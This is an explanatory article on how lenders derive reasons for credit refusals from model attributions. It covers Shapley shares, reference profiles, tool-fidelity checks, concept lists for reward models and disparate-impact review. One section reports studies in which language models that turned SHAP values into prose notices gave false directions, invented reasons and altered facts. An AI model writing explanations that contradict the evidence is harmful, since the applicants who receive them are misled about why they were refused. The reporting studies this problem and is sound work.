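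In the running example, a short medical response in non-standard English scores −3. The reference, a long non-medical response in standard English, scores 2, so there are 5 points to divide among the three properties. Switching from long to short lowers the score by 2 points, whatever order the properties are switched in. Switching to non-standard English lowers it by 3 points if the topic is already medical and otherwise doesn't change it. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so the average share for non-standard English is 1.5 points. By the same reasoning, the share for medical topic is also 1.5. Length has the largest share, so a lender giving only one reason would name length.

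Grouping features changes this result. If we treat non-standard English and medical topic as a single factor, it gets all 3 points of the penalty and ranks above length. Nair and colleagues group features because credit files often record nearly the same thing several times. They tested the method on simulated credit card customers whose files contained ten features. For one refused applicant, three of the four largest shares belonged to different measures of overdue payments, so a list of four separate reasons would have described essentially the same problem three times. After grouping, overdue payments accounted for 76% of the difference and length of credit history for 30%, with small negative shares for the rest.

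Grouping related features also avoids some unrealistic files. Switching one feature at a time can produce a file that no real applicant would have, such as one with several accounts overdue but nothing owed on them. A model may behave unreliably on such files, as models may on text with most of its words missing. Switching related features together keeps them consistent, though combinations of different factors can still be unusual.

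### The choice of reference profile

Nair and colleagues note that their method can use any reference in the approved region, but the choice of reference can change the leading reason. Suppose we compare the same short response with a long medical response in standard English, which also scores 2. The topic is now the same in both responses, so its share is 0, while length gets 2 and non-standard English gets 3. The notice would name non-standard English instead of length.

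Nair and colleagues say that lenders commonly use a profile with values at or near the maximum for every feature, and suggest that percentiles such as the median may be more reasonable. Another option is the approved profile closest to the applicant, which shows the smallest change that would have led to approval. That profile differs between applicants, which makes the method harder to explain to customers, and it depends on an estimated approval line.

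Their illustration uses the 75th percentile of each feature as the reference, with the scale for length of credit history reversed. An applicant with these values has an estimated probability of default of 1.6%, far below the refusal threshold of 25%. One refused applicant has a probability of 29.4%. In log-odds, this applicant missed approval by 0.22 but is 3.24 away from the reference. Length of credit history accounts for 59.5% of that distance and inquiries in the past year account for 31.2%. These shares describe the difference between the applicant and someone with very low risk, and only about 7% of that difference lies between the applicant and the approval threshold.

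Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the line between approval and refusal. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the comparison should involve the standard for approval. The first scorecard method in the official interpretation makes this kind of comparison. A nearby reference also serves the notice's educational purpose better, because it shows applicants where they fell short. Nair and colleagues' method allows such a reference, although their illustration doesn't use one. The argument is weakest in its legal support, because the official interpretation also accepts comparison with all applicants.

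Even a reference near the approval cutoff can leave the reasons for a refusal unsettled. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit files with six groups of features and a model that refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. (Sudjianto was also one of Nair's co-authors.) They calculated Baseline Shapley shares against 50 approved applicants whose scores were just good enough, then averaged the results. In one version, they drew the 50 at random from this score band. In the other, they chose the 50 in the band most similar to the refused applicant, measured by how often their files ended up in the same branches of the model's decision trees as the refused applicant's.

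The leading reason differed between the two versions for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, which is known in a simulation, changed the leading reason for only about 7%. When the applicants and references stayed the same, building the model with other software gave the same leading reason in 94–97% of cases. In this simulation, therefore, the choice among near-passing applicants affected the leading reason more than errors in the model did.

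The table shows one applicant for whom the reason changed. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was especially large. The applicant uses 53% of their available card credit and has a recent, seriously overdue account. The shares are in log-odds of default.

| | Random near-passing references | Similar near-passing references |
|---|---|---|
| Average card utilisation | 53% | 27% |
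| References with an overdue account | 54% | 100% |
| Share: overdue payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Share: card credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Share: length of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total difference, all factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Overdue payments explain the most in the first comparison. They account for more than the total difference because other factors count in the applicant's favour. In the second comparison, every reference also has an overdue account, so overdue payments explain less of the difference and the higher card utilisation explains more. The applicant and the model are the same in both comparisons, and the total is almost the same.

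Both lists are accurate, but they use different comparisons. The first compares the applicant with the typical person who barely passes, and the second with people who barely pass despite similar problems. An applicant told only that "card credit" was the main reason could reasonably conclude that the overdue account mattered less, which would be wrong under the first comparison. The official interpretation doesn't require lenders to disclose which comparison they used, so the applicant may have no way to tell.

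### Evidence about default

Sudjianto and Burakov also calculate a quantity that needs no reference profile. The conditional weight of evidence of a factor is the change in the log-odds of default when we learn that factor, given that we already know the rest of the file:

Wⱼ(x) = logit P(default | whole file) − logit P(default | file without factor j),

where logit p = log[p / (1 − p)]. Suppose applicants with the same file apart from card credit have a 10% chance of default, and learning about one applicant's card credit raises this to 20%. The odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the weight of evidence is log 2.25, or 0.81. For the applicant in the table, it was 2.01 for overdue payments and 1.05 for card credit. Both were bad signs, whichever references the lender used.

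Sudjianto and Burakov reject replacing the disputed shares with conditional weight of evidence, because it describes what a factor reveals about default, while a notice has to explain the score. The two measures can differ considerably. Among refused applicants, card credit's average share of the difference from random near-passing references was 0.42, but its average weight of evidence was only 0.19, partly because overdue payments and inquiries had already revealed some of the same financial stress. A lender must name a factor that was a principal reason for the refusal even if it adds little information about risk.

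The measure can also miss a reason. If a file records the same late payment in two places, each record has a conditional weight of evidence of zero, because the other already contains the same information. A list based on this measure would then leave out the late payment.

### Joint effects

Shanklin and colleagues' second question about Baseline Shapley is whether a notice should name the factors with the largest shares. In their example, a short credit history and high card utilisation together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Overdue payments raise the log-odds by 3 and inquiries by 2.5, each independently of the other factors.

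| Factor | Baseline Shapley share | Effect of correcting it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons lists overdue payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would improve the score more than correcting either of those listed. If the utilisation figure in the file were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, and the notice would have failed in one of its purposes.

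Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone is not enough to fix this. Shanklin and colleagues point to a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit for it in this ranking. Baseline Shapley would assign half the penalty to each. It also avoids counting a joint effect twice. In the table, its shares sum to the true difference of 9.5, while the effects of correcting each factor alone sum to 13.5.

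To see what the Shapley ranking rewards, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite it as a test of faithfulness. The tester replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values. For each group, the tester records how much the case for refusal weakens and what fraction of the named reasons the group contains. The test score is the correlation between the two. For a fixed number m of factors, the chance of drawing a group D is proportional to

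1 / [C(m, |D|) × |D| × (m − |D|)],

where C(m, |D|) is the number of groups of that size. Among notices with the same number of reasons, the one with the highest correlation is the one that Baseline Shapley selects.

With the three factors of the running example, all six groups are equally likely. The score rises by 4 on average when the group includes length and by 3 when it doesn't. For non-standard English, the averages are about 3.7 and 3.3. Length therefore ranks first in the test, even though changing the response to standard English would raise the score by 3 points and making it longer would raise it by only 2. Neither change alone would be enough, because the response would still score below 1.

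The Shapley ranking is appropriate for notices if "principal reason" means a factor with a large share of responsibility for the difference in scores, but it can go wrong if the term means a factor whose correction would help the applicant most. Shanklin and colleagues don't choose between these meanings, and they find nothing in the rules that does. The duty to name the actual principal reasons doesn't determine how to treat joint effects, and lenders don't have to state how much each reason contributed.

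The problem comes partly from the limit on length, since a notice with four reasons would name all four factors in the example. A lender could also treat credit history and utilisation as one factor, which would have a share of 4 and come first. But the combined reason is less specific, and the applicant would not know that correcting either part is enough.

### What the reader has to assume

A notice that only names factors leaves the reader to infer the rest. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan whose title refers to "hidden assumptions" behind principal reasons. The credit examples contain several such assumptions.

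One assumption is that the reader can guess the direction of each effect. The applicant in Sudjianto and Burakov's table has a credit history of 294 months, or more than 24 years, yet length of credit history has the second-largest share, 0.40, against random near-passing references. This is because Sudjianto and Burakov built an interaction into the simulation in which a short history lowers the risk of people who use much of their credit, so the result isn't evidence about real borrowers. But a lender with such a model could properly write "length of credit history" and say no more, and most readers would wrongly conclude that their history was too short.

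Nair and colleagues address this problem by restricting the model so that predicted risk only rises or only falls with a feature where experts expect that pattern. They applied this restriction to six of their ten features. The restricted neural network had an AUC of 0.797 on new data, compared with 0.787 for the unrestricted one, so the restriction did not reduce accuracy in this simulation.

Nair and colleagues also object to models whose estimates jump as a feature changes, as those of decision-tree models do. Two applicants on opposite sides of a jump can have almost identical files, and the difference in their estimated risk stays the same however similar the files are. A notice could correctly name the feature where the jump occurs, but Nair and colleagues think no lender could justify the rule to the applicant. The objection is weaker for models that combine many trees, because their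 jumps may be small.

Another assumption is that the applicant can act on the reasons. People can pay down a card balance much more easily than they can lengthen their credit history. Nair and colleagues suggest that a lender could compare the applicant with the closest approved profile that differs only in features the applicant can change. This comparison is useful for advice, but it gives every other feature a share of zero, including any that did most to raise the estimated risk. A lender that took its principal reasons from it could therefore break the rule against omitting a principal reason.

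Finally, the name of a factor may not identify what was wrong. Sudjianto and Burakov group card balance, credit limit and utilisation together because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit. A large share for the group could reflect a high balance, a low limit or both. In the case above, the applicant's limit was close to the average for the similar references and the balance was about twice theirs, which suggests giving utilisation as the reason. The lender has to make that comparison to give a specific reason, because the share covers the whole group.

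## Checking the reasons, and using the same checks on concept lists

Exact Shapley shares are impractical to compute when a model has hundreds of separate features. Lenders with such models rely on software that estimates the shares or uses a simpler method, and the results can be wrong. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) worked with FinRegLab to test on real credit files how well this software finds the reasons for a refusal.

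### The models and the tools

The files came from one of the three nationwide US credit bureaus and covered more than 600,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012. The team trained four models to predict whether an applicant would go bankrupt or fall seriously behind on a card within two years. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 features chosen by the lasso. A larger neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, used all 652 features. The team called the first two models simple and the other two complex.

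Five of the seven companies that supplied tools for the study took part in this task, and the team added four open-source versions. Each of the nine tools had to identify four features as the reasons for each of 3,000 refusals. An applicant counted as refused if XGBoost predicted a probability of default above 10%.

Six of the tools used SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley shares. Four of these named the features that raised the predicted risk most. The other two ranked features by the absolute size of their shares, so a feature that counted strongly in an applicant's favour could appear among the reasons for refusing them. The remaining three tools used LIME, which fits a simple surrogate model near the applicant's file.

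### The neighbour check and the perturbation check

Blattner and colleagues use "fidelity" more broadly than for the match between a surrogate and a model. For them, a tool has fidelity if it reliably identifies features relevant to the model's prediction. Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the team had to test the tools' fidelity indirectly.

The neighbour check asks whether the model also refuses other people who resemble the applicant on the named features:

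1. Take a refused applicant and the four features that the tool named.
2. Find another applicant whose values on those four features are as close as possible, ignoring the rest of the file.
3. Run the model on this neighbour and record whether it approves them.
4. Repeat this for every refused applicant, and compare the share of approved neighbours with the share when neighbours match on four random features instead.

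If the model approves many of the neighbours, something other than the four named features must have mattered. A low share is therefore good.

The perturbation check asks whether improving the named features lowers the predicted risk:

1. Take the refused applicant's file and move each named numerical feature by one standard deviation in the favourable direction, without leaving the range found in the data.
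2. Run the model on the edited file and record how far the probability of default falls, and whether it falls below 10%.
3. Do the same with four random features.
4. Do the same with the four features that correlate most strongly with the named ones.

Yes-or-no features and categories have no standard deviation, so in the main version of the check the team flipped the yes-or-no features and switched the categories, even when this made the file worse. A second version that made only favourable changes gave similar results.

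The check includes correlated features to detect whether the tool has named a feature that only correlates with the one the model uses. If it has, changing a correlated feature may lower the risk more than changing the named one. A concept list has the same problem when it names citations but the model responds to length.

The neighbour check is a kind of sufficiency test, because it keeps the named features and lets the others vary. The other features come from a real person's file, so the model is never tested on an impossible applicant. But real files also preserve correlations. People who match on card balance will tend to match on card utilisation too, and the check can't separate the effects of the two. The perturbation check can, but the files it creates may be unrealistic.

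### Which tools passed

The table gives averages for the two largest groups of tools. The four SHAP tools in it are the ones that named the features that raised the risk most.

| Model and features | Neighbours approved | Change in probability of default, percentage points | Refused applicants approved after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models, four SHAP tools | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| Complex models, three LIME tools | 28% | +1 | 3% |
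| Complex models, random features | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression, four SHAP tools | 9% | −7 | 9% |
| Logistic regression, three LIME tools | 18% | −12 | 16% |
| Logistic regression, random features | 27% | +1 | 2% |

On the complex models, the four SHAP tools always beat both random and correlated features. The LIME tools beat random features in only 78% of the neighbour tests and 56% of the perturbation tests. With the worst LIME tool, the model approved 42% of the neighbours, more than with random features. But using SHAP didn't guarantee a good result. With one of the tools that ranked shares by absolute size, the model approved 24% of the neighbours, compared with 6% for the worst of the other four. Open-source tools did about as well as commercial ones, so the method seems to have mattered more than the supplier.

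The two checks favour different tools for the logistic regression. The SHAP tools did better on neighbours, but the features LIME identified lowered the predicted risk more. Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME does well here because it explains a model with a linear approximation, which suits a logistic regression. A lender that ran only one check would choose a different tool depending on which check it ran.

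Even good reasons had small effects on the complex models. Changing the features named by the best tool got only 15% of refused applicants approved, though many of those still refused had started far from the threshold. Each of the 652 features contributes little, and the check changes four of them without changing the features that normally vary with them. This also explains how the model could refuse 96% of the neighbours but hardly respond when the features they shared were changed. The four named features identify a kind of applicant the model refuses, but they account for only part of the refusal.

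Blattner and colleagues also asked companies to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the XGBoost model, the most successful tool got 98% of applicants approved, but it changed an average of 235 features per person. The least successful tool changed four and got 7% approved. For the logistic regression, one tool got everyone approved with four changes, but 52% of those changes were outside the range observed in the data over a year.

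A tool's plan and its four reasons for refusal typically shared one or two features, and for 25–37% of applicants, depending on the model, they shared none. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish between a "principal reason" that is responsible for the score and one that is useful to the applicant. This small overlap shows that the two meanings lead to different lists in practice as well as in constructed examples.

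### When good tools name different reasons

Two tools can both pass these checks and still give an applicant different reasons. On the complex models, each pair of the four good SHAP tools shared, on average, only 1.79 of the four features they gave as reasons. To check whether such tools were describing the same problem in different words, Blattner and colleagues grouped the features and counted again.

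| Pairs of tools, complex models | Same feature | Same kind of information (14 groups) | Same loan product (4 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four SHAP tools | 1.79 | 2.25 | 3.10 |
| Three LIME tools | 0.31 | 1.51 | 2.41 |

They conclude that most of the disagreement among high-fidelity tools disappears once we group related features. The counts support a weaker claim. Grouping by kind of information, such as "credit utilisation" or "severe delinquency", removes only about a fifth of the disagreement. Grouping by loan product removes more than half, but it counts any two features about mortgages as a match. Agreement also rose sharply among the LIME tools, most of whose reasons were poor, so part of the increase must come simply from having fewer groups.

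Correlations give better evidence, because the team compared them with a random baseline. Features that two of the good SHAP tools listed in the same position had an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.17 for random pairs of features and 0.13 for the LIME tools. Good tools tend to choose related features, though the relation is often loose.

The good SHAP tools gave the same feature for XGBoost and the larger neural network only 30% of the time. This is not necessarily a fault in the tools, since two models can learn different patterns from the same data and base the same person's refusal on different features.

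FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a project summary for policymakers, recommends grouping related features into broader reason codes, especially for models with many inputs. A lender might combine payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late into "delinquency". But such a code would obscure another of the summary's examples, in which late mortgage payments raise the predicted risk much more when the mortgage is large. Naming both the late payments and the mortgage's size would be more exact, but applicants might then hurry to pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

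### What the checks leave open

Because the true reasons are unknown, Blattner and colleagues can show that a tool beats a benchmark or another tool, but not that it found the most important features. Beating random features is also weaker evidence when most of a model's features have little effect. That is true of most of the 652 features here, so four chosen at random are easy to beat. In a model with ten inputs, a random choice will often include an important one.

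The benchmarks also partly depend on the tools. The team used SHAP to decide which direction counts as an improvement for the random and correlated features. If SHAP gets a direction wrong, the benchmark feature moves the wrong way and becomes easier to beat.

The study does not cover the notice itself. The credit bureau required the team to hide some feature names, so the companies could not use their knowledge of lending and the features could not be translated into reason codes. Even if a tool passed both checks, the lender could still describe its results with a misleading phrase. The models were also less refined than those lenders use.

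### The same checks on a concept list

Blattner and colleagues tested only credit models, so their results do not show that the checks work on concept lists. The checks are still easy to apply to such lists, because they need only inputs with labelled concepts and a model we can run.

In the running example, a short medical response in non-standard English that cites no source scores −3, and the model rejects it. The table applies both checks to each reason a list might give.

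| Reason named | Responses with the same property that the model rejects | Rise in score when only this changes |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | 100% | 2 |
| No source cited | 90.1% | 0 |
| Non-standard English | 55% | 3 |
| Medical topic | 55% | 3 |

"Too short" passes the neighbour check, easily beating the model's 50.5% rejection rate across all responses and also beating the 75% average for a reason picked at random from the four. It does worse on the perturbation check. Lengthening the response raises the score by 2, which is exactly the average for the four possible changes, while changing only the English to standard English would raise it by 3. "Too short" therefore beats its closest correlate, citations, but loses to non-standard English, which the list doesn't mention.

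The neighbour check isn't enough on its own, because "No source cited" does well on it but fails the perturbation check completely. Conversely, "Non-standard English" does well on the perturbation check but barely predicts rejection, because the model accepts most long responses in non-standard English.

A list with two reasons can pass both checks. A list naming length and non-standard English passes because the model rejects every response that matches on both, and correcting both raises the score from −3 to 2, which is enough for acceptance. A list naming non-standard English and medical topic does equally well on neighbours, but correcting those two raises the score only to 0.

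Averages would hide this case. For 99% of short responses, lengthening raises the score by 2 and no other single change has any effect, so a list that always says "too short" would beat random concepts by a wide margin on average across the whole set. To catch this, a tester can also count the responses for which an unnamed concept did better than the named one.

With a real reward model, the neighbours should be responses to the same query, because a score of 2 may be high for one query and low for another. If a query has too few responses to find close matches, the tester can have a chatbot write more. For a judge that only picks between two responses, the neighbour would be another pair that differs in the same concepts, and the tester would check whether the judge makes the same choice.

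The perturbation check is harder to apply to concept lists. In a credit file, changing each numerical feature by one standard deviation keeps the changes comparable. Making a whole response more empathetic changes much more text than adding a citation, and may move the score more for that reason alone. The random and correlated benchmarks should therefore change about as much text as the edit to the named concept.

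### Reasons written by language models

Few applicants could understand a table of Shapley values, so some developers have a language model turn the values into reasons written in ordinary prose. This step can introduce errors, so the explanation can be false even when the list of values is correct.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested five language models on this task. They trained models to predict credit risk, employees leaving, students failing a school year and law students failing the bar exam, then selected 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each dataset. Each language model was given the person's profile and the three features with the largest absolute SHAP values, and was asked to explain the decision. Another language model extracted the claims from each explanation for comparison with the input. In a manual check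 of 100 extractions, 94 were fully correct.

| Language model | Feature values correct | Directions correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| ministral-14b | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

A feature's direction is whether it counted for or against the person. In 86% of the direction errors, the explanation presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two small models did this with more than half of all favourable features, and claude-sonnet-4-6 with 3%. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods", because they sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP values. In the employee data, for example, one to five years of experience always counted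 in a person's favour, but gpt-4o-mini presented it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases. It wrote that longer experience "correlates with stability and commitment".

That error had nothing to do with gender, but it affected women more, because 53% of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with only 26% of the men. As a result, gpt-4o-mini gave the correct direction of the most important feature for 37% of women and 70% of men.

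Some explanations contained invented reasons. For a third of the students, all three listed features counted towards passing, so the list contained no reason for the unfavourable prediction. Two of the language models made one up from the favourable features, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". The choice of features contributed to this, because ranking by absolute size, which also did badly in the credit study, can leave out everything that counted against the person. gpt-4o-mini also changed facts in other cases, telling employees with outside job offers that they had few.

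*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, by Pratama and Tseng (2026), proposes three checks that a lender could run automatically on each explanation before sending it:

- Membership: the explanation names only features from the list.
- Direction: it says correctly whether each feature raised or lowered the risk.
- Coverage: it mentions the most important feature.

They applied these to an explanation by phi-2, a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the credit model put the probability of default at 94%. The size of the loan had by far the largest effect, but the explanation never mentioned it. It attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and venture plans. According to the attributions, age, income and the venture lowered the risk, so three of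 the four claims the team could check got the direction of the effect wrong. Age was also not among the four features on the list.

The errors occurred even though the prompt told phi-2 to use the listed features and not to invent numbers, and the settings made its output repeatable. Pratama and Tseng recommend replacing any explanation that fails a check with a fixed template. They stress that one case can't show how often such failures happen, and phi-2 is much smaller than most of the models Van den Bulck and colleagues tested. The results for claude-sonnet-4-6 suggest that a better language model would remove most of the direction errors, though a lender writing to many thousands of applicants would still send some false reasons.

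The list phi-2 received was also less reliable than it looked. Pratama and Tseng had averaged the results of SHAP and LIME, which shared eight of their top ten features for the credit model as a whole but only one of their top three. SHAP ranked prior default sixteenth of seventeen features, even though, according to the paper, it influences the loan grade, which ranked second. A notice that left out prior default could describe the model accurately and still mislead the applicant about the decision.

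The membership, direction and coverage checks compare the prose with the list, so they can't detect a fault in the list. Suppose a language model receives the citation surrogate for the invented model and writes that a response scored low because it cites no source. The sentence passes all three checks because it names a listed concept, matches the surrogate's direction and covers the largest weight, even though the invented model ignores citations.

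## Does the list account for differences between groups?

A list of reasons can be right in almost every case and still not explain why one group gets worse results than another. Lenders have a separate procedure for finding these gaps and tracing them to features of the model. It developed under a federal rule that the CFPB changed in 2026, but the same calculations apply to any model that produces scores.

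### How lenders review a model

Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race. The Congressional Research Service (2025) defines disparate impact as disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group from a seemingly neutral policy, whatever the intention. The Supreme Court first applied the idea in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company's job criteria excluded a disproportionate number of Black applicants and weren't significantly related to doing the job well.

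Blattner and colleagues describe a disparate-impact claim against a lender as having three steps:

1. The applicant or regulator shows that a practice has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default.
3. The applicant or regulator shows that the lender could reasonably meet this need in another way with a smaller effect.

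Lenders' own reviews follow the same order. The second step may not rule out many features, because a feature is usually in a credit model because it helps predict default. Regulators have also looked for an understandable connection with creditworthiness, however. Much then depends on the third step, the search for a less discriminatory alternative. A lender might drop a feature or transform it, for instance by using the ratio of debt to income instead of income alone.

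For the first step, lenders usually calculate the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = acceptance rate of the protected group / acceptance rate of the comparison group.

A ratio of 1 means equal acceptance rates. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 warrants closer review. Blattner and colleagues describe 0.8 as a common industry benchmark rather than a fixed standard, and some firms told them they use 0.9 internally. Lenders also calculate the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the groups' average predictions divided by the standard deviation of all predictions. This measure doesn't depend on an approval cutoff. Values near 0.2 are usually acceptable, and 0.5 counts as medium to large.

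The table compares Black and Hispanic applicants with white applicants for each of the study's four credit card models. Each model's cutoff gives a predicted default rate of 5% among approved applicants.

| Model | Adverse impact ratio | Standardised mean difference | Gap in average predicted risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.57 | 10 |
| Small neural network | 0.68 | 0.56 | 9 |
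| XGBoost | 0.73 | 0.57 | 12 |
| Larger neural network | 0.81 | 0.55 | 10 |

None of these models used race, and only one reached a ratio of 0.8. Lenders' own models probably have smaller gaps, because lenders revise them after reviews that these models never went through. Which model is worst depends on the measure, since XGBoost has a better ratio than the logistic regression but a larger gap in average predicted risk. The ratio also changes with the cutoff, reaching 0.8 when the lender accepts applicants with a predicted risk of up to about 30–40%.

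In the test data, 22% of Black and Hispanic borrowers defaulted, compared with 13% of white borrowers. A model that predicts default well will reproduce some of this difference, so a gap between groups doesn't show that the model is wrong about risk. But the defaults may reflect discrimination. Advocacy groups argue that if lenders overcharged minority borrowers in the past, the extra cost caused some of the defaults, and a model trained on them will treat the result of unfair prices as a sign of risk.

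### Proxies and missing records of race

A model can disadvantage a group even if group membership is not one of its inputs, because other features, called proxies, stand in for it. Several features that each reveal little about a person can together act as a proxy.

In the invented model, non-standard English can be a proxy for being a non-native speaker. Suppose 10% of writers are non-native speakers, and 55% of their responses are in non-standard English, compared with 5% of other writers' responses. Native language is not an input to the model, but non-native speakers' responses still score 0.15 lower on average.

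Removing a proxy may close only part of the gap between groups. Suppose a developer removes non-standard English from the model's inputs and retrains it to match the old scores as closely as possible. The inputs still include spelling errors, which occur in 80% of responses in non-standard English and 5% of the others. The new model learns to penalise medical responses with spelling errors, and 46% of the gap remains. It also rejects 5% of the long medical responses in standard English, all of which the old model accepted.

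To measure a gap, a lender has to know which group each applicant belongs to. But Regulation B limits the collection of some protected information, as CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* notes, and Blattner and colleagues' credit files didn't record race. They inferred it from names and addresses using Bayes' rule:

P(race | name, place) = P(race | name) × P(place | race) / (sum of the same product over all races).

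Suppose an applicant's name suggests a 30% chance of being Black and a 70% chance of being white. If a Black American is ten times as likely as a white American to live on the applicant's block, the chance that the applicant is Black rises to 0.3 × 10 / (0.3 × 10 + 0.7), or 81%. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, name and address are unrelated.

Blattner and colleagues made two such estimates with different name software, updating each with the person's addresses in 2000 and 2010. They assigned a race only if it was the most likely in both estimates and had a probability of at least 80% in one. They made an exception for Black applicants because one program often classified Black people with surnames of European origin, such as Washington, as white.

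Mistakes in these labels usually make a gap look smaller. If 85% of the people labelled as minority applicants and 5% of those labelled as white actually belong to a minority, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8. This assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to credit risk, which may not be true, since a person's neighbourhood affects the label and may also be related to their credit record.

### Finding what drives a gap

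Blattner and colleagues tested 11 methods of finding the features behind a gap between groups, each of which selected ten features per model. Eight combined a measure of how much the model relies on a feature with a measure of how closely the feature is related to race. Two of these, for example, calculated each feature's average Shapley share for each group and selected the features with the largest differences between groups. The other three methods didn't measure how much the model relies on a feature.

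In one test, the tester equalises the named features across the groups and measures the gap again. If a method names bankruptcies, for example, the tester adds more white applicants with bankruptcies to the sample until bankruptcies are equally common in both groups. The other test is a perturbation check like the one for refusals, except that the tester changes all ten named features in the direction that should help the minority group.

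The table gives average adverse impact ratios across the methods, for a lender that rejects anyone with a predicted risk above 10%.

| Model | Original ratio | Three named features equalised | Three random features equalised | Ten named features changed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Small neural network | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| XGBoost | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
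| Larger neural network | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Equalising three features greatly reduced the gap, even in models that use 652 features. Equalising random features also worked well in the two simple models, which have only 44 features, so the advantage of the named features is clearest in the complex models.

A feature can differ greatly between groups without mattering to the model. The eight methods that took the model's reliance on a feature into account did much better than the rest. When the tester equalised one feature at a time, those based on SHAP beat random features in 98% of tests, compared with only 19% for the methods that ignored reliance.

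In the complex models, changing the ten features alone made the ratio worse. Much of this seems to come from the editing itself, since the check also flips yes-or-no features in unfavourable directions, and changing ten random features lowered the XGBoost ratio to 0.53. Measured by the standardised mean difference, changing the named features helped slightly, reducing the XGBoost gap from 0.57 to 0.51.

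The two tests differ because equalising a feature also changes the features correlated with it. White applicants with bankruptcies tend to have other problems in their files, so adding more of them makes the comparison group riskier overall. The result shows that the gap is between people with different kinds of credit history, but not that the model would treat the groups alike if it ignored bankruptcies.

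### Removing a gap

Blattner and colleagues also asked companies for alternative models with smaller gaps and similar accuracy. Two companies recommended dropping the features most responsible for the gap and retraining the model. For XGBoost, the better recommendation reduced the gap but greatly lowered accuracy, and the other lowered accuracy without reducing the gap. A third company suggested giving training cases different weights, which changed almost nothing, perhaps because it used only four distinct weights.

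Three automated methods did better. The research team's own method, joint optimisation, trains the model to minimise

prediction error + λ × (gap between groups),

where the gap is a version of the standardised mean difference. With λ = 0, the result is an ordinary model. Larger values put more weight on closing the gap, so a lender can train a series of models and choose among them. A second method combined this with adversarial debiasing, in which another model tries to guess an applicant's group from the credit model's output and the credit model is trained to make this difficult. The third searched through many combinations of features and settings without using race, leaving the lender to compare the results for each group afterwards.

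For XGBoost, these methods typically raised the adverse impact ratio by about 0.10 and lowered the AUC by about 0.025. With a cutoff of 20%, the original models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of white applicants. The fairest alternative from each method raised the approval rate for minority applicants by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, and the rate for white applicants by 2, 0 and 8 points, so the gap narrowed without fewer white applicants being approved. But the rate of false approvals among minority applicants also rose, by 7, 8 and 16 points, which would cost lenders money and leave some of those borrowers with debts they couldn't repay.

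The improvements carried over to a second set of applicants, 28% of whom were Black or Hispanic, compared with 20% in the first. When the companies searched for alternatives using data from the second set, without being told anyone's race, achieving the same improvement in fairness lowered AUC by only 1 or 2 points more.

A list can therefore describe a gap correctly and still be a poor guide to removing it. Bankruptcies may account for much of the difference between two groups' scores, but a model retrained without them can use similar information from hundreds of other features, as the model in the invented example did with spelling errors. Joint optimisation avoids this problem by penalising the gap, whichever features produce it. However, the evidence against dropping features comes from only a few attempts, and companies that could see every feature's name might have found better replacements.

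### The law after April 2026

Regulation B used to endorse an "effects test", another name for the disparate-impact standard. The CFPB removed it in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), 91 Fed. Reg. 21620, effective 21 July 2026. The regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't provide for the effects test.

The ban on disparate treatment remains and still covers some proxies. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* quotes new commentary that prohibits neutral criteria if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. A lender still breaks the rule if it picks a feature in order to exclude a group but, on the CFPB's reading, not if a model finds the same proxy during training and nobody intended the effect.

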